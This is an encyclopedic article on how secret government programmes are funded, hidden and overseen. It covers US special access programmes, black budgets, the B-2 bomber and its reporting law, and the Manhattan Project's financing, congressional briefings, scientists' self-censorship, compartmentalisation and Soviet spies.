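# Secret state computing programmes, from the Manhattan Project to classified AI: how they were run and overseen

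## How governments keep programmes secret and who may look inside

A secret state programme is a project that a government funds while withholding some facts about it from the public, and usually from most legislators. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Governments have since run codebreaking computers, surveillance systems and military aircraft in similar ways, and they now classify part of their work on artificial intelligence (AI). The Federation of American Scientists, in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, described the Manhattan Project as the template for later secret programmes, including its hidden budgets and how little it told Congress. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence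 (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

A legislature that funds a secret weapon needs to know what it is buying, but the more people who know, the more likely an adversary is to find out. Maroni (1989), in *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget*, a briefing by Congress's research service, described the problem as how to give legislators enough information to make sound decisions without a damaging leak.

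### What there is to hide

Officials can hide a programme's existence, purpose, cost, technical content or results, and can keep any one of these secret while the other four are public.

A government can hide one part of a programme while disclosing the rest. A hypothetical ministry that builds a computer to predict where foreign warships will sail could say openly that it wants to track fleets, publish its mathematics and weekly forecasts, and list a sum for "maritime research" in the budget, yet conceal that it has a dedicated machine and staff. It could instead show visitors the machine, accounts, mathematics and forecasts, but tell them that the purpose is rescue at sea when it is planning a blockade. It could hide only the cost, by spreading it through the accounts of ports and lighthouses, or only the mathematics. Or it could disclose all of this but never let outsiders learn whether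 the ships went where the computer predicted.

A government may acknowledge a programme but hide some of its details, or it may hide the programme's existence. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense admitted that it was developing a stealth bomber, the B-2, but hid the cost. It did not admit to having a stealth fighter, the F-117A, until November 1988.

### The tools of secrecy

Governments classify information by restricting it, by law or order, to people they have cleared to see it. In the United States, an executive order sets three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Nuclear weapons information has its own legal category, Restricted Data, and is secret from its creation without an official having to classify it.

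Under the need-to-know rule, people with a clearance may see only what their own task requires, not every file at their level. An authorised holder of the information judges who qualifies. Compartmentalisation extends the idea to a whole organisation. Managers divide a secret programme so that most participants know only their own part. At Northrop, which built the B-2, some subcontractors made parts without knowing which aircraft they were for. One former supervisor could not ask what certain members of his own staff were doing, so he could not check their work. "For all I knew, they were going to the movies every day," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Led to Sticker Shock*.

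A special access programme is a US classified programme with tighter access and reporting rules than its classification level alone would require. *Information Security*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, quotes the test in the Pentagon's regulations: normal safeguards must be insufficient to limit access, and the number of people who need access must be reasonably small. A U.S. Air Force instruction (1995) describes how the programmes work, including their lists of admitted people, their nicknames and sometimes classified code words, and the named officials who decide which cleared people have a need to know; rank alone does not grant access. Some of these programmes develop or buy equipment, while others cover intelligence or military operations, as GAO explained in 1989. The Pentagon acknowledges some of them and classifies the existence of others. People often call the unacknowledged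 ones "black programmes", an unofficial term that many also use loosely for anything with a classified budget.

A black budget is public money whose amount or purpose a government hides from the public and most legislators. The money may appear under a name that doesn't reveal its purpose, such as the Air Force research programme BERNIE, or in a classified annex to a spending bill. Money for a secret component may also come from the budget of the unclassified weapon that carries it. Estimates of the total are therefore poor. Maroni reported press estimates of $5.5 billion for 1981 and perhaps $24 billion to $35 billion in the 1990 budget request, and warned that both included some intelligence spending.

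Private contractors do much of the work, which puts another layer between a programme and its inspectors. In the 1980s the Defense Investigative Service checked security at contractors' plants for the Pentagon, but it had only partial authority, or none, over "carve-out" contracts, which the Pentagon had removed from its remit. Extra secrecy did not guarantee better protection. GAO's *Controls Over Classified Documents for a Special Access Program at Lockheed Corporation* (1986) compared two filing systems at the aircraft manufacturer. It found that the system for ordinary classified papers, which inspectors visited twice a year, was well managed and the one for special access papers was badly managed.

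### Who may look inside

Oversight is the power of someone outside a programme to learn what it does and to question or change it. Accountability is the duty of those in charge to explain their decisions and face consequences for them. Several bodies and people can provide some oversight, but their powers differ greatly.

Congressional committees control the money. The appropriations committees can refuse or cut it, and the armed services committees authorise defence programmes and attach conditions. The intelligence committees, which date from the inquiries of the 1970s, supervise the intelligence agencies, largely in private. Maroni described how access to the Pentagon's non-intelligence programmes worked in 1989. The chair and the senior minority member of each of four defence committees could see everything. Other legislators had to apply through them, and the Pentagon made the final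 decision, though it seldom refused a committee member whom a chair had recommended. Only a few committee staff had clearances, and none of them appears to have had access to every programme. Some staff said they gave these programmes closer attention than ordinary ones, but Maroni thought nobody outside the process could verify that.

An inspector general is an official inside a US department who audits and investigates it with some independence from its head. The Pentagon's inspector general keeps a specially cleared team for secret programmes. Only the Secretary of Defense can deny that team access, and Congress must then be told. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, until 2004 the General Accounting Office) works for Congress and can open a review on its own initiative or at a committee's request. Both offices can report findings and make recommendations, but neither can cancel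 a programme. Their full reports on special access programmes are usually classified.

Courts, unlike auditors, can order a government to stop a programme. But a court can act only when someone brings a case, and people rarely sue over a programme they have never heard of. The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence as a state secret.

Cleared scientific advisers can assess whether a technology is likely to work, which few legislators or judges can do. They normally report to the officials who asked for their advice, and those officials may ignore it. But expert criticism sometimes changes a design. *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026) reports that a "red team" exercise in 1981 tested the planned bomber against Soviet-style air defences and forced a redesign so that the aircraft could fly low as well as high.

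Whistleblowers are insiders who report wrongdoing. They may know more than any auditor, but they risk their careers or prosecution. Under a 1996 provision of the U.S. Code, certain secrecy agreements must let signatories disclose information to Congress, or to an authorised official where that is essential to reporting a breach of the law. The provision does not list journalists. The press cannot compel anyone to answer, but it is the only overseer that reaches the whole public. Tim Weiner won a Pulitzer Prize in 1988 for reporting on the Pentagon's secret research budget, and Collier lists such investigations among the important reasons Congress began to ask for more information.

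### The B-2 and the reporting law

In 1981, a year after the government disclosed its stealth research, Northrop won the contract for the B-2, a bomber that radar has difficulty detecting. The government kept the price secret, and insiders disagreed about whether it should. Verne Orr, the Secretary of the Air Force, recommended declassifying the budget in 1984, with the support of senior officers. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, blocked the idea then and again in 1985. Orr thought that an enemy would learn little from the figure and that the Air Force was not being fair to Congress. Weinberger said that he was resisting "the Soviets' desire to know". His position has some merit, since a large sum can show a rival which line of research has paid off. Maroni accepted this argument for programmes that the Pentagon denied having, but thought it much weaker for a bomber that everyone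 knew about.

Accounts differ on how many legislators knew the details. Collier says eight, but General Larry Welch, the Air Force chief of staff, insisted in 1989 that "dozens and dozens" of people in Congress had been fully aware. Both may be right if they refer to different years or different degrees of knowledge. The four defence committees have eight chairs and senior minority members in total, which matches Collier's figure.

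Members of Congress who were told secret figures could do little with them. Early in 1986 the Pentagon gave congressional leaders the cost of the stealth bomber in classified form, so they could not cite it in debate. Congress had to decide that year whether to back the bomber fully or buy more of the conventional B-1s, whose costs were public. Les Aspin, the chair of the House Armed Services Committee, complained that secrecy was preventing an informed argument, and he and the committee's senior Republican, Bill Dickinson, wrote to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger for the basic numbers. The Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Bomber Costs Revealed* reported that in June Weinberger released a single page putting the cost at $36.6 billion for 132 aircraft, or $277 million each, only $12 million more than a B-1. The executive had kept the figure secret while that suited it, and released it to win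 votes against cuts to the bomber's budget.

The 1986 figure was in 1981 dollars. The Air Force's estimate in 1988 was $68.1 billion, and the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that it rose to $70 billion the next June. Inflation explains part of the gap, so the price had not simply doubled. Critics in Congress were still angry that the Air Force had committed $22 billion before the public saw the larger total. Representative Mike Synar, who attended some of the secret briefings, called them neither straightforward nor candid.

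Secrecy seems to account for only a small part of the B-2 bomber's price. A former Pentagon official put the cost of the security measures at about 5% of the programme. GAO's *Status of the B-2 Bomber Program* (1990) attributed the growth in cost to an unfinished design at the start of manufacturing, underestimated material costs, a stretched schedule and the overlap of development with production. *Black Bomber Blues*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, pointed out that the famous price of $2 billion each reflects the small number of aircraft the Air Force eventually received, which was 21. But open argument about the cost started very late, after billions had been committed. When GAO testified in February 1990, the Air Force had completed only 1% of the planned flight tests.

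The B-2 was also one of the better-known programmes. In 1987 the Defense Investigative Service reviewed 101 special access programmes at 607 contractor sites. According to the House Armed Services Committee, the review found that a quarter of the contractors' special access operations had never been inspected, and that a "significant number" of programmes were illegitimate or unknown to the people supposed to police them. A Pentagon official called the second finding "completely wrong". GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1988) makes that denial hard to believe, because the auditors found that the Pentagon could not determine how many such programmes it had and, citing security, kept no complete list.

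Congress responded with a statute, now section 119 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. It passed the law on 4 December 1987 and tightened it in 1990. With those amendments, the section obliged the Secretary of Defense to:

- send the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses a yearly report with the total request for special access programmes and, for each one in the budget, a brief description, the milestones, the cost so far and estimates for the years ahead;
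- report each year on new programmes, with the justification for their special status, their estimated total cost and any existing programmes that resemble them;
- warn the committees of a planned declassification or change in classification, normally at least 14 days ahead;
- start no new programme until the committees have received notice and 30 days have passed.

The section makes a large exception for any item that the Secretary decides would harm national security if included in a report. That item goes only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, with the Secretary's reason. The 30-day wait does not give the committees a veto, so a committee that objects to what it reads has to persuade Congress to withhold the money or change the law.

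Only some of these reporting requirements are still in law, contrary to what Collier writes. A later provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* ended the duty to send the two yearly reports after 31 December 2021, and this had not changed by the end of 2024. The rules on new programmes and declassification survived. Congress itself seems to have overlooked that the duty had ended. In March 2022 it required similar reports to the four party leaders in the House and Senate on secret programmes elsewhere in government, including any that the President sets up. That law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, exempts the Pentagon on the ground that it "is required to submit reports" under section 119. The Pentagon may well go on sending the yearly reports. Another provision, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*, forbids it to cut off access that the defence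 committees already had, but that access is less useful if the committees do not know what to ask for.

Oversight practice improved after 1987, though unevenly. The title of a 1988 GAO report called for better procedures, and GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1992) was subtitled "Oversight of Special Access Programs Has Increased". GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1989) noted more reviewers, some of whom struggled to get timely access, and a growing number of Air Force and Navy contracts outside the Defense Investigative Service's reach. The government acknowledges the B-21, the B-2's successor, and publishes its budget request, but Defense One (2018) reported that only a small number of lawmakers and staff could see the details. The Pentagon's inspector general later examined whether the B-21 was too secret, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the evaluation was classified.

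### Money and use

Nearly everything in section 119 concerns money and performance: what a programme costs, whether it meets its milestones, and whether it duplicates another. For a new programme, the section requires the Secretary to justify the secrecy, but not to explain when the government would use the result or against whom. An agency can build a surveillance system on time and within budget and then use it against people whom the law protects, and an auditor who checked only the accounts would find nothing wrong. This gap in accountability is tolerable for a bomber, since its use in war is hard to hide, but it matters more for a computer, which can work for years without anyone outside noticing. Collier similarly thinks that in military AI, the conflict between secrecy and accountability has less to do with cost than with the morality of AI-assisted targeting.

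Five questions help to compare secret programmes. Who paid, and did they know what they were paying for? Who knew about the programme, and which of the five hidden things did they know? Who could stop the work or its use, rather than only object? Did an auditor, an insider, an enemy or an accident reveal the failures? Did the public learn of the programme while there was still something to decide, or only afterwards?

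## The Manhattan Project: money, Congress and command

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942, but scientists and civilian officials had started the work. In 1939 the physicists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about the military use of uranium fission, and he set up a small Uranium Committee to investigate. By 1941 the chief organiser was Vannevar Bush, director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the government's wartime research agency. On 9 October that year Bush described British findings on a bomb to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, Roosevelt told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production without his permission.

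Bush wanted the Army to take over once large-scale construction began. Its Corps of Engineers knew how to build factories, and the Army could guard them. Roosevelt agreed to the transfer in March 1942, provided Bush was certain that the War Department had arranged for "absolute secrecy" (Roosevelt, 1942, *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*).

### Who was in charge

General Leslie Groves of the Corps of Engineers ran the project. Above him was the Military Policy Committee, which grew out of a meeting on 23 September 1942 between Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army's chief of staff George Marshall, Bush and others. *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942) lists the committee's members as Bush (chairman, with the chemist James Conant as his alternate), Rear Admiral W. R. Purnell, Major General W. D. Styer and Groves. The committee controlled the development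 and manufacture of the bombs and the plans for using them.

The committee that supervised Groves reported to Wallace, Stimson and Marshall. Those three men, with Bush and Conant, made up the Top Policy Group, which had handled broad policy on uranium since late 1941, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office. Only the President stood above them. A handful of people could therefore settle almost anything quickly, but hardly anyone supervised the project without also helping to run it. Groves himself sat on the committee, and Bush and Conant belonged both to it and to the group that dealt with its reports.

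The Army paid, and companies and universities did most of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, where physicists designed the bomb. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, contractors separated the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. A map in the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* marks several hundred production sites, most of them far smaller than these three.

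In December 1942 Bush's committee asked Roosevelt to allow certain unusual contracts, under which the government would pay all the costs and protect the contractors against any loss, including claims for deaths. It explained that one of the hazards, though very unlikely, could mean "the complete destruction of life within a large area". No company could sensibly have carried such a risk, but these terms gave contractors less reason to economise. A few officials were also accepting a danger on behalf of neighbours who did not know that it existed. The committee did consider the danger when it chose sites. It had planned to put the plutonium plant in Tennessee with the others, then decided that the plant might need an isolated site to protect people nearby.

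By the end of 1946 the Army had spent $2.19 billion, according to a figure from Groves quoted in Pry (2010), *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*. The historian Alex Wellerstein puts the peak workforce at about 125,000, in June 1944, or nearly one American in every thousand. Hanford and Oak Ridge took about 80% of the money and Los Alamos only 4%, according to Wellerstein (2013), *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*. The government therefore had to conceal mostly heavy construction, which is difficult to do. At Oak Ridge, Pry writes, the government gave more than 1,000 residents three weeks to leave and $34 an acre for their land, without telling them or the state's governor why. Within months, a town of 75,000 people had replaced them.

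### From $6,000 to $2 billion

Early funding was small. In February 1940 the Army and Navy transferred $6,000 to buy materials, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official account of the project. The Uranium Committee operated within the Bureau of Standards, a federal physics laboratory, so Congress was already funding it without knowing.

Roosevelt indicated at the meeting in October 1941 that he would find the money for more work, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. At a meeting on 16 December, nine days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Bush estimated that engineering plans and pilot plants would cost four or five million dollars. Smyth noted that Harold Smith of the Budget Bureau attended, so the executive's budget office knew about the work some two years before the leaders of Congress did.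 On 18 December the scientists' committee gave Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, $400,000 to continue developing a way to separate uranium with magnets.

The sums were much larger a year later, when the Military Policy Committee's report of 15 December 1942 put the cost of the whole programme at about $400 million. The Corps of Engineers had already supplied $85 million from its construction funds, and the committee wanted the other $315 million early in 1943. Bush sent the report to Roosevelt with a letter advising him to ask Congress for a sum to spend at his own discretion, because defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011) treats this letter as the beginning of secret nuclear budgets in the United States. Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December.

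The Army found a simpler route than the one Bush had suggested. For the first year and a half, Groves drew as needed on money that Congress had already voted to the War Department. He had to seek new money only for the fiscal years 1945 and 1946, the first of which began in July 1944. The Army then hid the project's needs inside requests for other things. Most of the money up to July 1945 came from two broad Army budget headings, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production". Even a legislator who read the bill closely could not have told from these headings that the Army was building a bomb. Congress authorised $800 million for it in 1944 alone, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

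### What Congress knew

Pry shows that seven members of Congress, from both parties, knew what the project's money was for, contrary to some accounts that Congress knew nothing about the project. In the House they were the Speaker, Sam Rayburn, the majority leader, John McCormack, and the minority leader, Joseph Martin. In the Senate they were the majority leader, Alben Barkley, the minority leader, Wallace White, and the two senior members of the subcommittee on military appropriations, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges.

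In 1962, Groves described the wartime House briefing. Stimson went through the spending to date, the money in hand, the likely future cost and the construction schedule. Marshall explained how the bomb fitted into the plans for the war, and Bush outlined the science and what the weapon might do. The three House leaders approved without reservation. They agreed that Rayburn would learn in advance where the Army would place its requests in the bill, and that the three of them would tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items. Other members would hear only the most general reasons.

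Groves was writing almost twenty years later, about a meeting that reflected well on his project, but a document from the time supports the outline of his account. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, supervised the "Expediting Production" money. In February 1945 he reminded Stimson that Stimson had talked to the Speaker and other leaders "a year or so ago" (Patterson, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, 1945). That puts the conversation in about early 1944, when the Army was about to need new funds and more than a year after Roosevelt had approved the full-scale plants. Historians have long known most of this story, but the New York Times presented it as a discovery in January 2024. *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2024) reports the historian Barton Bernstein's complaint that the reporter had overlooked decades of scholarship and made a number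 of errors.

More than seven legislators knew something about the project. Patterson wrote that he and Marshall had discussed it off the record with the House subcommittee on military appropriations, and that the War Department had told its members why the sums under the two headings were so large. In early February 1945 he asked another subcommittee, which dealt with requests for extra money, for permission to move other Army funds into "Expediting Production". He told its members that the money was for the Manhattan District project, that the President had directed the work and that it had cost $1.2 billion so far. He refused to answer several other questions, but nobody on the subcommittee opposed the transfer.

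These members knew that the project existed, what the Army called it and roughly what it had cost, but not its purpose. The cost was three times the estimate Roosevelt had approved in 1942, but a member who had never seen that estimate could not tell from the cost alone that the project was over budget.

Many other members had heard rumours. Patterson pointed out that the project employed 120,000 people and struggled to recruit enough of them, and that constituents were telling their representatives about waste and expensive housing. He noticed "a growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. In 1947, Senator Millard Tydings recalled a more trusting mood. He said Marshall had asked the Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars and told the members not to ask what it was for, and they had asked only whether a billion would be enough. Tydings may have embellished the story, but the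 House leaders had agreed to much the same thing.

### Truman and Engel ask questions

In March 1941 the Senate set up a special committee under Harry Truman to investigate defence spending. It had seven members and, according to the U.S. Senate, an initial budget of $15,000. In June 1943 the committee started asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was acquiring the Hanford site. According to OSTI's *Harry Truman*, Groves had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site out of his investigation, and Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for it. Patterson recalled that the committee once decided to visit Pasco and the War Department refused to allow it.

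Truman, the Senate's main investigator of war spending, thus accepted the word of one minister, Stimson, instead of investigating what became one of the most expensive projects of the war. He had some reason to trust Stimson, who in turn had some reason to be careful with him. According to a biography that Wellerstein cites, Truman worked out something of the project's aim and leaked it to a constituent. OSTI says he did not realise at the time that he had come across the Manhattan Project. Both accounts can be true if he knew about a new weapon but not which programme it belonged to.

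Truman left the committee in 1944 to run for vice president. Wallace had been in the inner circle as vice president, but Truman was not, and Stimson fully briefed him only after Roosevelt died in April 1945. Roosevelt had evidently chosen whom to tell person by person, without regard to who might succeed him.

Albert Engel, a Michigan representative on the House subcommittee on military appropriations, was harder to put off. Early in 1944 he insisted on visiting the project at once to check stories of waste, but Patterson talked him out of it. A year later Engel wrote to Stimson, and Patterson and Groves went to see Engel and two colleagues, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson assured them that Bush and other eminent people backed the project, that the country's most capable companies were doing the work and that Groves worked on it full time. He also told them that he did not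 know what the project was. If that was true, Patterson could not have judged whether the money was well spent, even though he supervised one of the project's two main accounts.

Engel answered that it was his duty to find out what the War Department was buying, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Taber and Wigglesworth, who were friendlier, suggested showing him roughly how much the project had spent on land, roads, housing and industrial plant. Engel thought this might be enough, though he still badly wanted to visit Tennessee. The House was due to debate the subcommittee's report within days. Patterson recommended that Stimson provide the figures, which he believed would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested that congressional leaders pick two senators and two representatives to tour the two main plants. Wellerstein reports that Engel eventually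 gave up his threat to raise the matter in open debate.

Patterson's advice weakens the case for refusing Engel everything until then. A list of what the Army had paid for roads and houses would have helped an enemy very little, although the total would have shown that the project was huge. The War Department could have prepared such a list a year earlier, when Engel first asked about waste. Patterson recommended it only once Engel could make trouble over a vote the Army needed.

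### Checks inside the project

With Congress at a distance, any regular check on the design or the cost had to come from inside. One important check took place in November 1942, when the project's leaders brought in a group of engineers with industrial experience, including W. K. Lewis, to review the whole plan from a manufacturer's point of view. They compared three ways of producing the explosive:

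- Gaseous diffusion separates the useful uranium by passing it as a gas through thousands of stages. The engineers thought that this method had the best overall chance of success, and put the plant at roughly $150 million.
- A nuclear reactor, or "pile", turns ordinary uranium into plutonium. They thought that it might give the earliest result, at roughly $100 million, but that it carried many uncertainties.
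- Lawrence's electromagnetic method would have needed at least 22,000 separation units to make a kilogram a day. The engineers did not consider that practical unless the output of each unit rose about fivefold. They recommended a plant of only 110 units, for about $10 million, to make samples for physicists to test.

*The Manhattan Project* explains that Conant thought the reviewing engineers were wrong about the electromagnetic method. On 10 December he and the engineers compromised on a plant of intermediate size. According to OSTI, the draft report to Roosevelt also departed from their advice by leaving out the pilot stage for the reactor. The engineers therefore had real influence, and the project's leaders had to argue with people who knew how to build factories. But the engineers had about three weeks, and they answered to the officials whose plan they were reviewing.

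Bush's committee warned the President that the total cost could not be estimated "even approximately", because too much was still unknown. It also explained why its figures had gone up since June. Physicists now thought a bomb would need 15 to 25 kilograms of explosive material instead of 5 to 10, which meant bigger plants. The committee had also hoped to cut four production methods to one or two within six months, but had only got down to three.

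The final bill was more than five times the estimate of $400 million. Wellerstein argues that secrecy masked the overrun, and he is right that hardly anyone outside could object as the total rose. But secrecy probably did not cause most of the overrun, because the Army was rushing to build several kinds of factory at once that no one had built before. A lack of later decision points may have mattered more. In 1941 Roosevelt had told Bush to return for permission before production began, and Bush did so. Wellerstein describes nothing comparable after December 1942, when the funds, in his words, "seamlessly increased".

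The same small group also discussed how to use the bomb. The Military Policy Committee considered where to drop the first one as early as 5 May 1943, and Arjun Makhijani sees fragmentary evidence in the records that planners already expected the target to be Japanese rather than German. The project had begun out of fear of a German bomb, so this was a large change of purpose. Wellerstein counts fewer than a dozen people who took any part in these discussions. Marshall told the House leaders about the bomb's place in the war plans, but by Groves's account they approved only the spending.

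### Was this oversight?

Pry, who wrote for a Pentagon agency, argues that the project depended on Congress and that historians have underrated Congress's role. The leaders of both parties learned what the weapon was, agreed to pay for it and persuaded their colleagues to go along. Bush defended the arrangement in a 1949 book. He wrote that a politician succeeds by knowing whom to trust, and so members of Congress had trusted their leaders, who had trusted Stimson. The danger also seemed pressing, and in 1942 Bush's committee told Roosevelt that Germany might be six months or a year ahead. Germany never seriously tried to build a bomb, but the committee had almost no information and could not have known that.

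Pry's paper is less reliable on how the project was organised. It says the administration considered and rejected a Military Policy Committee that would have put Congress in charge, but Bush's 1942 report shows that a committee of that name existed and had no legislators on it.

Wellerstein takes a much harsher view. He thinks the government told a few politicians about the bomb so that they would approve the money and keep the others quiet. He also points to letters in which Bush worried that no appropriations committee would believe an atomic bomb was more than science fiction. In those letters Bush was afraid of losing the vote, which is a much worse reason for avoiding a committee than fear of a leak. Wellerstein adds that Bush was probably right about how a committee would have reacted. If so, normal oversight might have stopped the project, and whether that counts against oversight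 depends on what one thinks of the bomb.

The timing and terms of the briefings favour Wellerstein's reading. The House leaders heard about the bomb only when the Army needed new money from them, after more than a year of building. Everything they knew came from Stimson, Marshall and Bush, and they had no scientist or auditor of their own to check what they were told. They could have refused the money, so their consent mattered. But they also agreed to stop other members from asking questions, which were Congress's only means of finding waste or error.

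The need to hide the weapon from Germany was a good reason to keep its purpose from most of Congress, even though Soviet spies learned about it anyway. It did not justify keeping a member of the appropriations subcommittee from checking the price of housing. Most legislators found out what they had paid for when the public did, after the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Smyth's account of the project reached Congress on 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Congress could still decide who would control atomic energy in peacetime, as it did in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, but it was too late to influence the decisions to build and use the bomb.

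## The Manhattan Project: secrecy, spies and dissent

In 1939, three years before the US Army took charge of the bomb project, a few physicists tried to keep uranium research secret by agreement among themselves. Leo Szilard led them. In London in 1933, he had thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron makes an atom release two more neutrons, each of those acts on another atom, and the energy multiplies. When he learned in January 1939 that German chemists had split uranium, he feared that Germany would make a bomb from it.

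### The physicists' own censorship

Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, who replied "Nuts!" Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the dispute from the physicists' letters and telegrams. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play the idea down out of prudence, while Szilard thought it prudent to assume the worst. In March, experiments by both men showed that uranium does release neutrons when it splits. They sent their papers to a journal, then met Edward Teller, another refugee physicist, to discuss holding back publication. Teller sided with Szilard, and Fermi accepted the majority's decision.

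Under the plan, physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date of each discovery but delay publication. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading physicists in Britain and America agreed, but Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact and needed published results to raise money. A misleading American press release had also convinced his group that the news was already out. In April 1939 they published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom released. The figure was somewhat too high, but it persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

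A second attempt to withhold fission research, in 1940, went better. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American journals published on the subject, with no government involvement. Szilard had already persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that reactors could make plutonium, which nobody had yet discovered. According to Bernstein's *Secrets*, the discoverers of plutonium submitted two letters about it to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war.

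Szilard also asked Fermi to withhold his measurement showing that graphite could slow the neutrons in a reactor without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper but withheld it. German physicists got this measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. But Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that Soviet physicists published accurate graphite measurements in a prominent journal, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed Germany but may have made little difference, because the German project fell far behind for other reasons.

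Secrecy slowed the Americans too. In 1941 Lyman Briggs, the head of the Uranium Committee, received a British report that a bomb was feasible and kept it in his files for months without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist on the British project, flew over to find out why nobody had answered, and told Ernest Lawrence about the results. The British also had to explain that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, which the Americans had overlooked for two years. Poor management was partly to blame for the delay, but Briggs could keep the report from his scientists only because it was secret.

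### Compartmentalisation and the exception at Los Alamos

Groves applied the need-to-know rule across the whole project. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

The rule could be dangerous. Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that staff at Oak Ridge were handling enriched uranium without knowing how easily it could start a chain reaction. The Army officers in charge knew roughly how much metal a bomb needed and kept the amounts well below that. They did not know that a much smaller amount could start a chain reaction in solution, because water slows neutrons. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed the problem. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, sent Feynman to explain the physics, with instructions to say that Los Alamos could not take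 responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told.

Groves at first wanted Los Alamos to be a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform. Oppenheimer did not much mind the uniforms, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, but he insisted that the scientists be able to talk freely to one another inside the laboratory. He wanted this because the design depended on nuclear physics, metallurgy and explosives, so a group could not know in advance whose results it would need. In mid-1944 new measurements showed that the planned plutonium bomb would not work, and Oppenheimer reorganised much of the laboratory around a different design within weeks. The change would have been far harder if each group had known only its own task.

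Groves and Oppenheimer settled on a compromise, which Oppenheimer set out in a memo reproduced in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*. The laboratory would restrict some information internally, but much less than Groves wanted. The compromise's best-known feature was a weekly colloquium. In the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork*, Ben Diven, who worked at the laboratory, recalls that every staff member could attend and that Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion of everything. The Army kept the fence, the guards and the censorship of mail. These arrangements did little to stop a staff member who wanted to help another country.

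### Leaks and spies

Most of the project's 1,500 or more leak cases seem to have been accidents. In one example from the official history, cited by the Federation of American Scientists, clergymen in the South alarmed security officers by preaching about the energy in uranium-235. The officers traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. Security officers usually reprimanded careless employees and warned them about the Espionage Act. They also took corrective action in more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for handling classified material.

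The project's security officers were much less successful against spies. The official history counts about 100 suspected espionage cases. Aftergood (2014) quotes a 1944 page from it, which claims that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) blamed a "huge blind spot" about the Soviet Union, then an American ally. That is a slight overstatement, because the Army and the FBI knew in 1943 that Soviet agents were trying to reach scientists at Berkeley. The officers' main mistake was believing they had stopped those agents.

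The first important leak came before the Manhattan Project existed. According to Ord, in September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, gave Moscow a summary of the British report that Briggs had filed away. The Soviet government may therefore have read it slightly before most American physicists did.

The most damaging later leaks concerned implosion, the design used against Nagasaki. Explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it is dense enough for a chain reaction to spread before the ball flies apart. Three people at Los Alamos passed on details:

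- Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, joined the British atomic programme in 1941 and came to Los Alamos in August 1944. He supplied detailed documents on the bomb's design.
- Theodore Hall, an American physicist, was 19 when he approached the Soviets in 1944. He gave them a description of implosion that October.
- David Greenglass, an Army machinist, worked on the shaped explosives, or "lenses", that focus the blast inwards. He described these and the device that supplies the first neutrons.

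The spies acted mainly from political conviction. Hall said at the time that he did not want the Soviet Union to face blackmail after the war. Ord writes that Soviet recruiters rarely offered money, because appeals to the good of the world worked better.

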